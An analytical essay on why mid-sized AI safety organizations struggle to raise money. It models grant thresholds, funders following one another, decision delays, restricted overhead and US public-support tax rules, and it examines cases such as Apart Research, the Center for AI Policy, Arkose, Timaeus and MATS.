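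Lightcone Commons, the newer pooled round, pays its evaluators 2% of the money they direct. They earn $1,000 for a $50,000 grant and $20,000 for a $1 million one. Funders already had a reason to prefer large grants, and this fee gives evaluators one too. The round's founder, Oliver Habryka, says that many of the most effective grants are small, but finding them will depend on evaluators looking for them despite the lower pay.

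### Early grants and new grantmakers

A small grant can be worth a lot of evaluation time if it might start something important. The usual example is Coefficient's first grant to the training programme MATS, $250,000 in 2019. In the model, such a grant has a high d. If a $100,000 grant has a one in twenty chance of producing $10 million of extra good, its expected benefit is $500,000, so d is 5. This lowers the minimum grant size from $400,000 to $40,000.

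This argument is strongest for new projects, because funders know the least and can learn the most about them. A group like Marram has already shown roughly what it can do, and it may be less likely to become another MATS. Funders may therefore choose new projects over it for their potential, or institutes for their size.

Hiring more grantmakers would make their time less scarce, and funders are trying to do so. Coefficient's technical team wanted three or four more in late 2025. In May 2026 Muehlhauser extended a hiring deadline because of insufficient applications, but a commenter later posted a rejection email that mentioned more than 1,500 applications. Both could be true if few applicants met Coefficient's standard. Muehlhauser defended that standard partly because managers have little time to supervise new people. Mendel expected to lower it slightly but feared that lowering it further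 would do long-term damage, and admitted that this could be the wrong choice.

Newcomers also have trouble learning the job from outside because funders keep most of their reasoning in private documents, as a speaker in *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven* (2026) complained. Hazell estimated from archived staff lists that Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in the three years to the end of 2025. Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone.

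If money triples while staff numbers double, w rises by half and the minimum in the example goes from $400,000 to $600,000. If investigators also halve the time they spend on each grant, the minimum falls to $300,000. In June 2026, Hazell thought AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before, so the minimum may be falling even though grantmakers are still scarce.

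## Why several partial grants may not cover a budget

An organization that can't get one grant large enough for its whole budget can try to combine several smaller ones. Suppose it needs $1 million and asks five funders for $200,000 each. Each funder has an even chance of agreeing and decides independently. On average the organization will raise $500,000. It gets the full sum only if all five agree, and the chance of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance of raising at least $800,000 is 19%.

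Even if five funders each have an independent 80% chance of granting $200,000, the organization has only a 33% chance of receiving the full $1 million, though its expected funding is $800,000. For an even chance of the full sum, each funder would have to be 87% likely to agree. A new project that needs only one $200,000 grant doesn't have this problem.

The organization could apply to more funders than it needs. If it sends fourteen applications, each with a 50% chance of success, it has a 91% chance of winning at least five grants. But Coefficient Giving tells its applicants to expect roughly 20 hours of work, and at that rate fourteen applications would take 280 hours, or seven weeks of the director's time. The organization would also need to find fourteen funders willing to make grants of this size, and Marram, the hypothetical testing group with eight staff, would struggle to find half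 as many.

The effect of a shortfall depends on what the partial sum can buy. A research group that raises $600,000 may be able to hire three people instead of five. A training programme that must rent a building for a fixed term may be unable to run at all on 60% of its budget, and a funder who foresees this may refuse to commit before the others do.

### When funders follow one another

Now let the largest of the five funders decide first, still with even odds. Each of the other four copies it with probability c and otherwise makes up its own mind, again with even odds. The chance that all five agree becomes:

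0.5 × ((1 + c)/2)⁴

The chance that all five refuse is the same, and the average stays at $500,000 whatever the value of c.

| Chance that each funder copies the first | Nothing | $200,000 to $800,000 | $1 million | At least $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 94% | 3% | 81% |
| 50% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 63% |
| 80% | 33% | 34% | 33% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

If funders completely copy each other's decisions, five applications amount to a single application for $1 million. This raises the chance of success from 3% to 50% for an organization that can do nothing useful with less than the full sum, but it is bad for one that could survive on $400,000.

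Copying is worse for almost everyone when funders copy refusals but not approvals. Suppose that a refusal by the first funder cuts each of the others' odds to 10%, while an approval doesn't raise their odds above 50%, perhaps because they assume the applicant no longer needs them. The average raised falls to $340,000 and the chance of raising nothing rises to 33%, while the chance of raising the full sum is still only 3%.

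A small funder can have good reasons to follow a large one's decision. Suppose half of all applicants deserve a grant. The large funder investigates thoroughly and is right 80% of the time, while the small funder takes a quick look and is right 65% of the time. If the small funder likes an applicant that the large one has turned down, the probability that the applicant is good is 32% (odds of 0.2/0.8 × 0.65/0.35, or about 0.46 to 1). The small funder should therefore refuse despite its own opinion. If ten small funders reason this way one after another, the applicant could get nothing even if all ten like it.

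This reasoning fails when the large funder has refused for other reasons. Suppose it turns down half of its applicants because it has no time to look at them. Overall, it refuses 60% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, and a small funder that likes a refused applicant should think it 55% likely to be good. Hazell described plausibly good proposals at Coefficient that failed mostly for lack of staff time, so other funders should want to know why Coefficient turned someone down. Often the applicant can't tell them, because funders give little feedback.

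The evidence that AI safety funders copy the largest one is indirect. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, short posts by Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser, recalled that when Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's name at the time) refused a grant, people used to be able to roughly assume that most of its staff thought other grants were more cost-effective. The commenter thought people should stop talking about the organization this way. By then Good Ventures, its main funder, had stopped funding whole categories of work, so a refusal could simply mean that a project fell into one of them.

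Funders can also reach the same decision without copying each other, because an applicant who approaches two funders may in effect be asking the same few people twice. EA Funds and Open Philanthropy had overlapping staff in 2023, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023). The chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, had both taken jobs at Open Philanthropy and planned to step down as chairs as the two organizations separated. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors on their own AI safety grants, so one investigation can influence several donors' decisions.

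Research on other foundations provides a little more evidence. *Allocative Failures*, a set of case studies of international development grants, found that foundations award them through personal networks. *The different effect of location on interlocking boards and rewards in grantmaking* (Paarlberg, 2017) notes that the limited research available suggests foundations favor the largest and best-established organizations. Funders copying one another would produce that pattern, but so would funders who know the same people or choose familiar names to save time.

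At least one AI safety funder has filled gaps left by other funders instead of copying them. Todd reports that SFF allocated more than $19 million in its 2024 round, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, in response to opportunities that Good Ventures and others had left unfunded. He also encouraged small donors to find promising new groups and refer them to Open Philanthropy. The largest funder would then be following the small ones.

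### Waiting for an answer

Marram spends $80,000 a month, so it spends $320,000 during a four-month wait for a decision. If it had $480,000 when it applied, it has $160,000 left when the decision comes, enough for two more months. If the funder refuses and Marram then applies to another with the same timetable, it will run out of money two months before the second decision.

An organization has to start closing before its money runs out. Suppose it would cost Marram $160,000 to close properly, including notice pay, rent and the time to finish its reports. A responsible director has to start when only that much is left, which is the day the funder's answer is due. If the answer comes three weeks late, the staff will already have their notices, and the best of them may have accepted other jobs by the time the funder says yes.

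If funders also wait for each other, Marram may need four months for the first answer and another four for the rest. Those eight months would cost $640,000, more than it had at the start.

A late decision can cause a crisis even when a grant is likely to be renewed. Suppose Marram's main grant ends in December and its funder, which holds one round a year, is 90% likely to renew it. The funder promises an answer in October but sends it in January. By November the director has to choose between giving notice to staff who will probably be able to stay and spending the money set aside for closing. If Marram misses the round, it needs another $960,000 to reach the next one.

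Having more funders makes small losses more likely and a total loss much less likely. With five equal funders that decide independently and are each 90% likely to renew, Marram keeps all five in 59% of years. In the other 41%, it has to replace at least $192,000. It loses two or more funders in only 8% of years, whereas a single funder with the same odds would leave it with nothing in 10%. Most directors would probably prefer the five, although they would spend far more time on applications and reports.

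A reserve of $320,000 would let Marram wait for one decision without touching its other money, but small charities have few ways to build one. They generally can't save anything from a restricted grant. Before the pandemic, general support had stayed at about 20% of foundation grants, and multiyear general support was rarer, according to CEP's *Foundations Respond to Crisis*. If Marram received 20% of its budget as general support and saved a tenth of that, it would put away $19,200 a year and take almost 17 years to reach $320,000. Donors may also feel that a charity with savings needs their money less than one that is about to close.

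### Well-funded projects and unpaid accountants

Restricted grants can leave an organization short of money even when they add up to its whole budget. Suppose Marram's $960,000 budget consists of $660,000 for research, mostly researchers' pay and computing, and $300,000 for core costs (the director, an operations manager, the accountant and the rent). It wins four restricted grants of $240,000, each allowing 10% for overhead, the cap that the Foresight Institute set in 2026.

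The grants add up to Marram's entire budget, but too much of the money is for research. They provide $864,000 for research, which is $204,000 more than Marram's research costs. They provide $96,000 for everything else, which is $204,000 too little, so Marram can't pay both its director and its rent.

More project grants won't necessarily help. At 10% overhead, Marram would need $3 million in grants to cover its core costs, and it would have to do all the research it had promised in return. Another $240,000 project would bring in $24,000 for overhead. If the project added $50,000 in management, bookkeeping and office costs, Marram's shortfall would grow by $26,000.

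Careful budgeting can reduce the problem, because some funders let an organization count part of its rent and its director's pay as direct costs of a project. But Marram can't honestly charge a project for the weeks its director spends seeking next year's funding.

Restrictions also make grants harder to combine. If two funders each offer Marram $200,000 for the same $200,000 set of tests, it can use only one offer unless the other funder agrees to pay for something else. Funders with similar preferences may compete to support one popular project while the rest of the organization runs out of money.

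### The US public support test

American charities that depend on one rich donor may also have a legal problem. US tax law treats a charity as a private foundation, with stricter rules, unless it qualifies as a public charity. Many charities qualify by showing that enough of their money comes from the public. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes two tests for this, both measured over five years. Charities that rely on donations usually use the one that requires at least a third of their support to come from public sources. A charity that falls short can still pass with 10% if other facts show it has a public character. The alternative test also counts income from sales and fees.

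The IRS instructions for 2025 tell charities how to count their support under the usual test:

- A gift from a person, company or private foundation counts as public only up to 2% of the charity's total support over the five years. The whole gift still counts towards the total. Close relatives and businesses that a donor controls count as the same donor.
- Government grants and grants from other publicly supported charities count in full.
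- Investment income counts towards the total but not as public support.
- Fees for charitable work, such as a training course, normally stay out of the calculation.

Under *26 CFR § 1.170A–9* (2014), the 2% cap still applies if a donor gives money to a public charity or a government body and earmarks it for Marram.

Suppose Marram has had $4.8 million of support over five years, so that the cap is $96,000 per donor:

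| Source | Amount given | Amount that counts as public |
|---|---|---|
| One private foundation | $4,000,000 | $96,000 |
| One public charity that makes grants | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Eight unrelated people giving $50,000 each | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $4,800,000 | $896,000 |

Marram's public support is about 19%, which is too low for the one-third test but high enough for the 10% test if Marram also makes a continuing effort to raise money from the public, government or other public charities. The regulation lists other facts that count in a charity's favor, including a board of experts and regular publication of widely used studies, which should help a research group. If the private foundation had provided the whole $4.8 million, Marram's public support would have been 2% and it would have failed both tests.

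These rules limit how much a private foundation can safely give. Even if every other dollar counts in full, its share can't exceed about 69% under the one-third test or 92% under the 10% version. Adding more private foundations helps little. If five each pay a fifth of the budget, each counts for only 2%, for a total of exactly 10%. A charity funded only by large private donors would need 17 of them to reach a third.

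For its first five years, a new charity counts as public if it can reasonably be expected to pass the test. In its sixth year it has to pass on its actual figures, either for years one to five or for years two to six. An older charity becomes a private foundation if it fails two years in a row. It then has to file a different tax return and pay tax on its investment income, and other private foundations have to follow stricter rules when they give to it. A group that began with seed grants may therefore first have to pass the test on its actual figures just as it wins its largest grants.

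A charity can exclude an "unusual grant" from the calculation, meaning a large, unexpected gift from a disinterested donor that would otherwise endanger the charity's status. It can ask the IRS to confirm the exception. The accounting firm EY (2025) advised in April that the claim is weaker if the donor is a founder or insider, or if the charity doesn't regularly ask the public for money. A grant that the same foundation renews every year is hard to call unexpected, so it is less likely to qualify than a single surprise gift.

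How money reaches a charity can matter more than who chose to give it. Many rich people give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. According to Hopkins' Nonprofit Counsel's *Case Made for Jettisoning Proposal to Change Public Support Regulation*, the law treats such a grant as coming from the charity that holds the account and counts it in full as public support. If Marram's $4 million had come this way, its public support would have been 100% instead of 19%. The IRS said in a notice that the government was considering a change to stop donors from using these accounts to get around the rules for private foundations. In October, EY (2025) reported that the subject was no longer in the government's plan for 2025–26 and that its future was unclear.

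### Limits on one funder's share

Coefficient has historically had no firm limit on its share of a grantee's budget. It was nervous about paying more than half and often tried to pay what it considered its fair share of the money available for a group, sometimes about two-thirds, but it has paid as much as 95%. Todd wrote in 2024 that even organizations eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from that source, which he considered extreme centralization.

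Grantees themselves often want to limit how much they get from one funder. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. A group that depends on one funder can't easily disagree with it, and may have no other source of money if the funder loses interest. According to *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project*, GiveWell once capped its requests to Good Ventures at 20% of the cost of its work on top charities and 50% of the cost of the Open Philanthropy Project, then part of GiveWell. Todd also mentions think tanks outside the US that don't want to appear to be influenced by an American organization.

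A limit makes the largest grant depend on the smaller ones. If Coefficient provides at most half of a budget, each dollar from someone else makes room for another dollar from Coefficient. Coefficient describes this as an implicit match, and has occasionally offered formal matching grants as well. If the limit is a share s of the budget, each outside dollar makes room for s/(1 − s) dollars. The effect on Marram, which needs $960,000, would be large:

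| Largest funder's maximum share | What Marram must raise elsewhere | Marram's budget if it raises only $100,000 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $480,000 | $200,000 |
| Two-thirds | $320,000 | $300,000 |
| 80% | $192,000 | $500,000 |
| 95% | $48,000 | $960,000 |

The same rule is much easier for a new project to meet. With a 50% limit, a project that costs $150,000 needs $75,000 from other funders, which a single small fund could provide. Marram needs $480,000, which is more than most small funds will give one group.

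If no second funder exists, a strict limit of any size leaves Marram with nothing, however much the large funder likes its work. Coefficient's willingness to go as high as 95% suggests it would usually make an exception rather than let a good group close for this reason. A think tank that sets its own limit to protect its reputation has a harder choice, because taking the money would mean giving up the independence the limit was supposed to protect.

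## What happened to AI safety organizations that tried to grow

In the spring of 2025, Apart Research had eight staff, published papers and past grants from at least five funders, but was a few weeks from running out of money. Two other small organizations closed that year for lack of funding. Meanwhile, a research group that had started with $143,000 two years earlier received its first grants above $1 million, partly from the same funders that Apart depended on.

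### Apart Research

Apart runs weekend hackathons where anyone can try AI safety research. The best teams get a few weeks of coaching, and some then join a part-time fellowship that aims to produce a published paper. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported some of the first events. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2022)* records two grants from December 2022, totaling $130,050, for four hackathons.

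Two and a half years later, Apart Research (2025) counted 22 peer-reviewed papers, 42 hackathons with more than 3,500 participants, and 26 people placed at other organizations. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months and wanted 40% more, $954,800, for the next 12. Its existing money would run out in June. According to the appeal, $477,400 would keep the research and events going until the end of the year, and $238,700 would pay for three months. With $120,000, Apart could keep developing its software tools, but only after cutting staff and all its programmes.

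The emergency followed the LTFF's rejection of Apart's grant application. Apart had been confident of getting the money because it had achieved more than it promised with its previous grant. According to its leaders, the application was the second-highest rated of those their contact at the fund was handling, but the fund was short of money and turned Apart down because the request was too large. This is only Apart's account, but the fund's own figures make it plausible. The LTFF gave away about $1.2 million in all of 2025, so even a $300,000 grant to Apart would have been a quarter of the total.

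Apart denied guesses by some readers of the appeal that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support. The foundation had made a few small grants, which Apart called pivotal, but had shown limited interest in funding growth. Apart's leaders said that grantmakers tended to reveal their doubts only after they had decided, when it was too late to answer them. Slow replies from funders also left the public campaign only three weeks to reach its target.

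Apart lacked general support for its hackathons and fellowships as a whole, which was harder to find than restricted grants for research. It knew of only three main funders for general support: Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF. Its general support grants had ranged from $90,000 to $400,000, so it would have needed three grants at the top of that range or eleven at the bottom to cover the year's budget.

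Apart's leaders were unusually open about their mistakes. They had sized the team on the assumption that funding would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, and they had expected donors to give more as AI became more powerful. They hadn't kept track of the LTFF's finances. They spent too little time meeting funders in person in San Francisco and London, and their applications included too few personal stories, which turned out to matter to donors. Many people in the field also saw Apart as a club for undergraduates, although its leaders estimated that 30% to 40% of hackathon participants were mid-career technical professionals.

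Extending the trend was probably the most damaging of these mistakes, because a smaller team could have survived longer after the LTFF's refusal. Apart's leaders said it might have been better to stay at their mid-2024 size. They also pointed out that the fast pace of AI development was a reason to grow, and that they had increased the budget by no more than half in a year.

Early in the campaign, Apart's Manifund page had raised $346, and the site wouldn't pay out anything until the total reached $10,000. More donors followed, and Apart survived, but with a smaller team. Its co-founder Esben Kran became chairman and interim chief executive while also building a for-profit sister company, and Apart told supporters it was reorganizing. By November 2025 it had about four full-time staff and was asking for new donations, including $80,000 to $100,000 for each of three possible hires. The earlier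 campaign presumably hadn't raised enough to keep the whole team, though some people may have left for other reasons.

Apart Research's hackathons kept growing anyway. One that month had more than 1,000 participants, making it Apart's largest yet. Staff time limited the fellowship more than the hackathons. Apart said that with more capacity it could have had two papers, instead of one, accepted to the main conference at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning meeting.

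By October 2026 Apart had eight staff again, but they were mostly different people. Of the six team members named in the 2025 appeal, only Jaime Raldúa Veuthey remained, now as chief executive. The work had changed too. Apart Research's *About* lists first a new research division that studies whether advanced AI manipulates people. Four of the eight staff are research scientists or evaluation engineers, one coordinates the hackathons, and another leads the fellowship.

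During the campaign, Apart's leaders had said that groups with a single technical agenda found it easier to raise money. They added that they could solve their own funding problem by switching to something less useful, but that doing so would be silly. They may not think the new research is less useful. It builds on DarkBench, Apart's test for manipulative behavior in chatbots, which won a rare distinction at a major conference in 2025. Still, counting Apart simply as a survivor misses that it recovered after moving towards the kind of work it had described as easier to fund. Apart still organizes hackathons, and Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) announces one for December 11 to 13.

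### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, including a licensing system for the most advanced AI. In two years it held eight briefings and more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. It also persuaded three offices to change draft bills, in one case to give a safety office more power. It closed in 2025 when it could no longer pay for its operations. SFF had funded it more than once, but other large funders had declined.

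A former staff member who wrote about the closure thought funders had set too high a standard for advocacy. Funders worry that a clumsy lobbyist could make AI safety a partisan cause or help pass a bad law, which Congress would be unlikely to repeal. They also worry that a weak group will use up the little time lawmakers have for the subject. The staff member accepted the first concern but thought AI was becoming a political issue anyway, so keeping careful advocates out might make things worse. The staff member doubted the concern about lawmakers' time, because a congressman who came to CAIP's demonstration of AI risks had since attended other AI safety events.

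The same account described ways funders might favor research over advocacy. AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. The major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and people tend to fund what they know. More than ten fellowships trained researchers, while none trained people to go directly into advocacy. Someone familiar with AI safety funding told the staff member that direct advocacy probably got about 2.5% of the money, or around $20 million out of $800 million a year.

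These figures are too rough to support strong conclusions. The staff member was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%, a wide range partly because funders don't publish all of their political grants. Even an exact figure wouldn't show that advocacy was underfunded, since a good lobbying group may cost less than a good laboratory.

American tax law also made it harder for CAIP to raise money. Groups that mainly lobby usually register as 501(c)(4) organizations, and donors can't deduct gifts to them. Foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes often can't give to them, which by the former staff member's estimate rules out about 38% of American giving. Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to entrepreneurs, leaves such groups out of its AI recommendations, and the LTFF doesn't appear to have funded any. So a lobbying group has fewer possible funders than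 a research group of the same size, whether it needs $200,000 or $5 million.

The former staff member spoke to several people who knew the funding world well, and most of them thought funders had turned CAIP down because of problems specific to CAIP. It had hired too quickly, it lacked technical expertise, and some staff were in the wrong roles even after it restructured. Its leaders also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two of the founding team left early. Nobody in these conversations thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

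The former staff member came to give CAIP's own mistakes more weight. This is fairly strong evidence because the staff member wanted readers to fund more advocacy and had an incentive to blame the funders. However, someone who worked in government relations and knew CAIP's director described the team as strong and experienced, and thought it was a bad time to lose it because the federal government was likely to try to override state AI laws.

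Some people suspected that one major funder had stopped funding CAIP and others had followed. Another observer disputed this and had heard that several funders who are happy to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered CAIP and decided against it for their own reasons. Neither side named the funders. If the observer is right, CAIP is a poor example of funders copying each other, although they may all have been cautious about lobbying.

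Other advocacy groups did raise money. Good Ventures made a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which built the largest team of its kind in Washington. Encode, which campaigns in Congress and the states, received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from SFF. So funders were willing to pay for advocacy when they trusted the people doing it. CAIP probably failed because it had real weaknesses in a field where funders were especially unforgiving, and its size seems to have played little part.

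### Arkose

Arkose, the nonprofit that held calls with machine learning professionals, was a closer decision for funders, several of whom said it fell just short of their standard. Shortly before it closed in 2025, Arkose asked for $200,000, which, along with its remaining money, would have kept it going for a year. Its budget was therefore near the bottom of the mid-stage range.

The organization sought only enough money to keep all of its work running. It asked small donors what they could give and promised to collect the money only if the offers added up to enough. This protected donors from paying for half a year of work that would then stop. It also meant that ten offers of $15,000 would have made no difference.

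Arkose expected to hold 300 to 800 more calls during the year, so the $200,000 would have worked out to $250 to $670 per call. The often-quoted finding that 78% of participants said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety is based only on the 52% who answered the survey. If the rest got nothing from their calls, the true share would be about 41%, and each person helped would have cost roughly $600 to $1,600. That seems cheap if a call really brings a professor into safety research a few months earlier, which Arkose considered a great result, but it would be poor value if most of the professors reported getting involved sooner but didn't actually do so.

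Arkose suspected that funders worried a bad call might put a senior researcher off AI safety for good. The funders had told it so little that it could only guess. Because it also had a short runway, it chose to close rather than redesign its work in the hope of pleasing them.

Another project, AISS, ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the LTFF. By then, its head had decided that even if the grant came through, they wouldn't want to be in charge the next time the project needed funding.

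### Timaeus

Timaeus crossed the mid-stage range quickly. It uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how training shapes the behavior of AI models. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, provided its first $143,000. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, has said the money let the group start months earlier than it otherwise would have.

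SFF added $455,000 later that year. Hubinger and Kidd had publicly explained why they supported Timaeus, and Manifund thinks this probably helped persuade SFF. Manifund was trying to attract donors to regranting when it made that claim, but the claim is plausible because SFF's recommenders have little time for each application, and a respected researcher's written opinion would save them some of it.

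Timaeus received further funding from Manifund and SFF in 2024. In January 2025, 17 months after Timaeus's first grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,557,000 for its operating expenses, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. Open Philanthropy split this sum into two grants, but Manifund seems to count it as one grant of $1.5 million, and lists another $2 million grant that year.

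Each new funder gave Timaeus roughly three times as much as the one before ($143,000, then $455,000, then $1.56 million), so it never had to persuade a funder to give ten times its largest previous grant. Apart had also received money from SFF and Open Philanthropy, but when it needed a larger sum in 2025, neither provided it in time.

In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported a $160 million grant from Coefficient in early July, about a month after Resolution was set up. The grant was eighty times the largest Timaeus had received, and it paid for a new team with a much larger plan rather than the next step in a small nonprofit's growth. Manifund estimated that about half of the founding team came from Timaeus and half from the British government's AI Security Institute, and admitted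 that Irving himself might deserve much of the credit.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is the base amount, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the research needs. Coefficient is the only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to find others once it has results.

Coefficient Giving took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirm the grant, whereas Apart had spent much of 2025 waiting for funders. The organizations' size and reputation probably don't explain the whole difference, because Coefficient changed its procedures in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after they first spoke. An application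 from Apart might also have moved faster in 2026, though Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and few directors of mid-stage organizations have a comparable credential.

### MATS

The training programme MATS started as a side project of students connected to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, citing MATS as an important grantee that had looked unimpressive at first.

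MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. In 2026 it began running three fellowships a year. It offered each fellow on its ten-week autumn programme $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel (MATS, 2026). The monthly payments alone come to about $30,000 per fellow, or about $3 million for a cohort of 100. If all three fellowships are that large and pay the same, these payments total about $9 million a year, or 36 times the original grant, excluding housing, meals, travel and staff.

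Apart is a useful comparison because both groups train people for AI safety research and received early money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to support this kind of work and to consider small groups, so something else must explain why one became an institute and the other nearly closed.

One possibility is that MATS gets better results. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. By 2025 Apart had put 105 people through its fellowship and counted 26 placements, which would be at most about a quarter of its fellows. But the two programmes choose different people. MATS can pick the strongest from a huge number of applicants, many of whom might have found safety jobs without it. Apart is remote and part-time, and is partly meant for people who can't leave a job to find out whether they like the field, so a lower placement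 rate is unsurprising.

Apart's leaders would probably also cite location and contacts. MATS fellows work with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood, so people who know the funders also know the programme firsthand. Apart had participants around the world, and its leaders thought this had left them poorly connected in the San Francisco area. Open Philanthropy never published a comparison of the two programmes, so it is hard to say whether its grantmakers judged Apart less useful or just knew it less well.

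MATS also started at least three years earlier, so it had more time to build a record. By the time Apart needed a large grant, a funder could compare every new training programme with one that already worked.

### FAR.AI and four quieter cases

FAR.AI, founded in 2022, secured more than $30 million from at least five funders in 2025. Besides doubling its number of researchers, it planned to set up a technical governance team, train more than 20 fellows a year and hold three workshops a year instead of two, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

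Like Apart, FAR.AI combines research with building up the field. It also runs a shared office in Berkeley, California, where many AI safety groups work, so its staff could meet some of the people who might fund or recommend it. But it already had 15 researchers when it secured the $30 million, and had published research on how even superhuman AI systems can be made to fail. The announcement shows how much an established laboratory can raise, but gives little information about how FAR.AI got through its first two years.

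Apollo Research avoided most of the problem by starting with eight people and $2 million. Two other groups started much smaller. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker spent $7,200 on five weeks of Rob Long's time so that, instead of applying for jobs, Long could study whether AI systems might be conscious. Long founded Eleos AI about a year later. According to Manifund (2026), Eleos has since raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. Both look for their own grantees, and funders of that kind are the hardest to apply to.

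ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, ran part-time on a budget of $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it $38,000. The money let its founder, Jordan Schneider, cut back on the consulting he did to support himself. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff, and its later funders include Macroscopic and Coefficient.

ALTER, an Israeli group that works mainly on AI policy and standards, expects its basic budget to be covered until the end of 2028, but would like more money for extra staff (ALTER, 2026). Most of the expected funding comes from Coefficient and from matching grants from SFF's Speculation Grants, although ALTER was still finalizing some of it. There may be many organizations like this, with secure salaries and unfunded plans. They are easy to overlook because they have little reason to launch an emergency appeal and nobody writes about them as success stories.

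### The cases side by side

The table includes only funders that the organizations, their staff or their backers have named, so the real numbers may be higher. A dash means they give no figure.

| Organization | Kind of work | First known grant | First above $1 million | Time taken | Funders named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Technical research | $143,000, August 2023 | $1.56 million, January 2025 | 17 months | 3 | Merged into Resolution in 2026 |
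| FAR.AI | Technical research and events | — | By 2025 | At most 3 years from founding | 5 | Over $30 million committed in 2025 |
| Apollo Research | Testing AI models | $2 million from two funders, 2023 | 2023 | None | 3 | Around 40 people |
| Eleos AI | Research on AI consciousness and welfare | $7,200, October 2023 | More than $2 million in total by 2026 | About 3 years at most | 3 | Tests models for AI companies |
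| MATS | Training | $250,000, 2019 | — | — | 1 | About 100 fellows at a time |
| ChinaTalk | Media | $38,000, from September 2023 | — | — | 4 | Five full-time staff |
| ALTER | Policy and standards | — | — | — | 2 | Basic budget tentatively covered to 2028 |
| Apart Research | Training and research | $130,050, from December 2022 | None reported by mid-2025 | More than 2.5 years | 5 | Fell from eight staff to four, now eight again |
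| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying | — | — | — | 1 | Closed in 2025 |
| Arkose | Outreach to researchers | — | — | — | — | Closed in 2025 |

Apart had received money from many funders, more than Timaeus had, but this didn't protect it. Timaeus, unlike Apart, had a funder ready to make a much larger grant each time it grew.

All four groups that mainly do research grew, while three of the other six got into serious trouble. This pattern fits Apart's claim that technical groups have an easier time, but it could easily be due to chance. If the three troubled groups had been picked at random from the ten, there would have been a one in six chance that none of them was a research group (20 of the 120 possible sets of three). The evidence is weaker than those odds suggest, because it is easy to find some pattern in ten cases after looking at them.

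Three out of ten can't be used to estimate how often mid-stage organizations fail, because of how these cases were found. Four of the successes (Timaeus, Apollo, Eleos and ChinaTalk) come from Manifund's fundraising posts. Manifund had an AI model rank its past regrants in hindsight and put six of the top eight in its list of hits. The troubled groups are included because they asked for money in public or explained why they were closing. A group whose founders quietly took other jobs would be missing, and so would most groups whose grants arrived on time.

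These cases show that a group can go from a small regrant to more than $1 million in under a year and a half, so newcomers can reach the middle of the funding range. They also show that a group with published papers, several past funders and a growing audience can still lose half its staff, as Apart did. Both happened in 2025, when Coefficient doubled its commitments to technical AI safety and fieldbuilding, so a general shortage of money is a poor explanation for Apart's trouble.

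Apart and CAIP also both expanded too quickly, a mistake that had little to do with funders' preferences about size. Apart assumed its income would keep rising, and CAIP hired faster than it could find the right people. The groups that grew successfully may have taken the same risk and been luckier, but Resolution and FAR.AI announced their largest expansions after their funders had committed the money.

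A fairer sample would include every project that received its first grant in the same year, whatever became of it. Manifund publishes all its regrants, so someone could start with those from 2023 and find out how many recipients later tried to raise $500,000 and how many succeeded.

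## Other explanations for the shortfalls

An organization with eight staff can run out of money for reasons unrelated to its size. Funders may have judged its work too weak. It may do a kind of work that the field's main donor won't fund, or it may have hired people before securing the money to pay them. There may also be a shortage that does depend on size but is worst among individuals and new projects and eases as organizations grow.

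### Weak proposals

Favaloro, who set up a new technical grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave the clearest statement that good proposals are scarce. A forum user had complained that the foundation supported surprisingly little technical safety work and had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for it. Favaloro agreed that too little staff time had held back its giving for a year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But when the foundation looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

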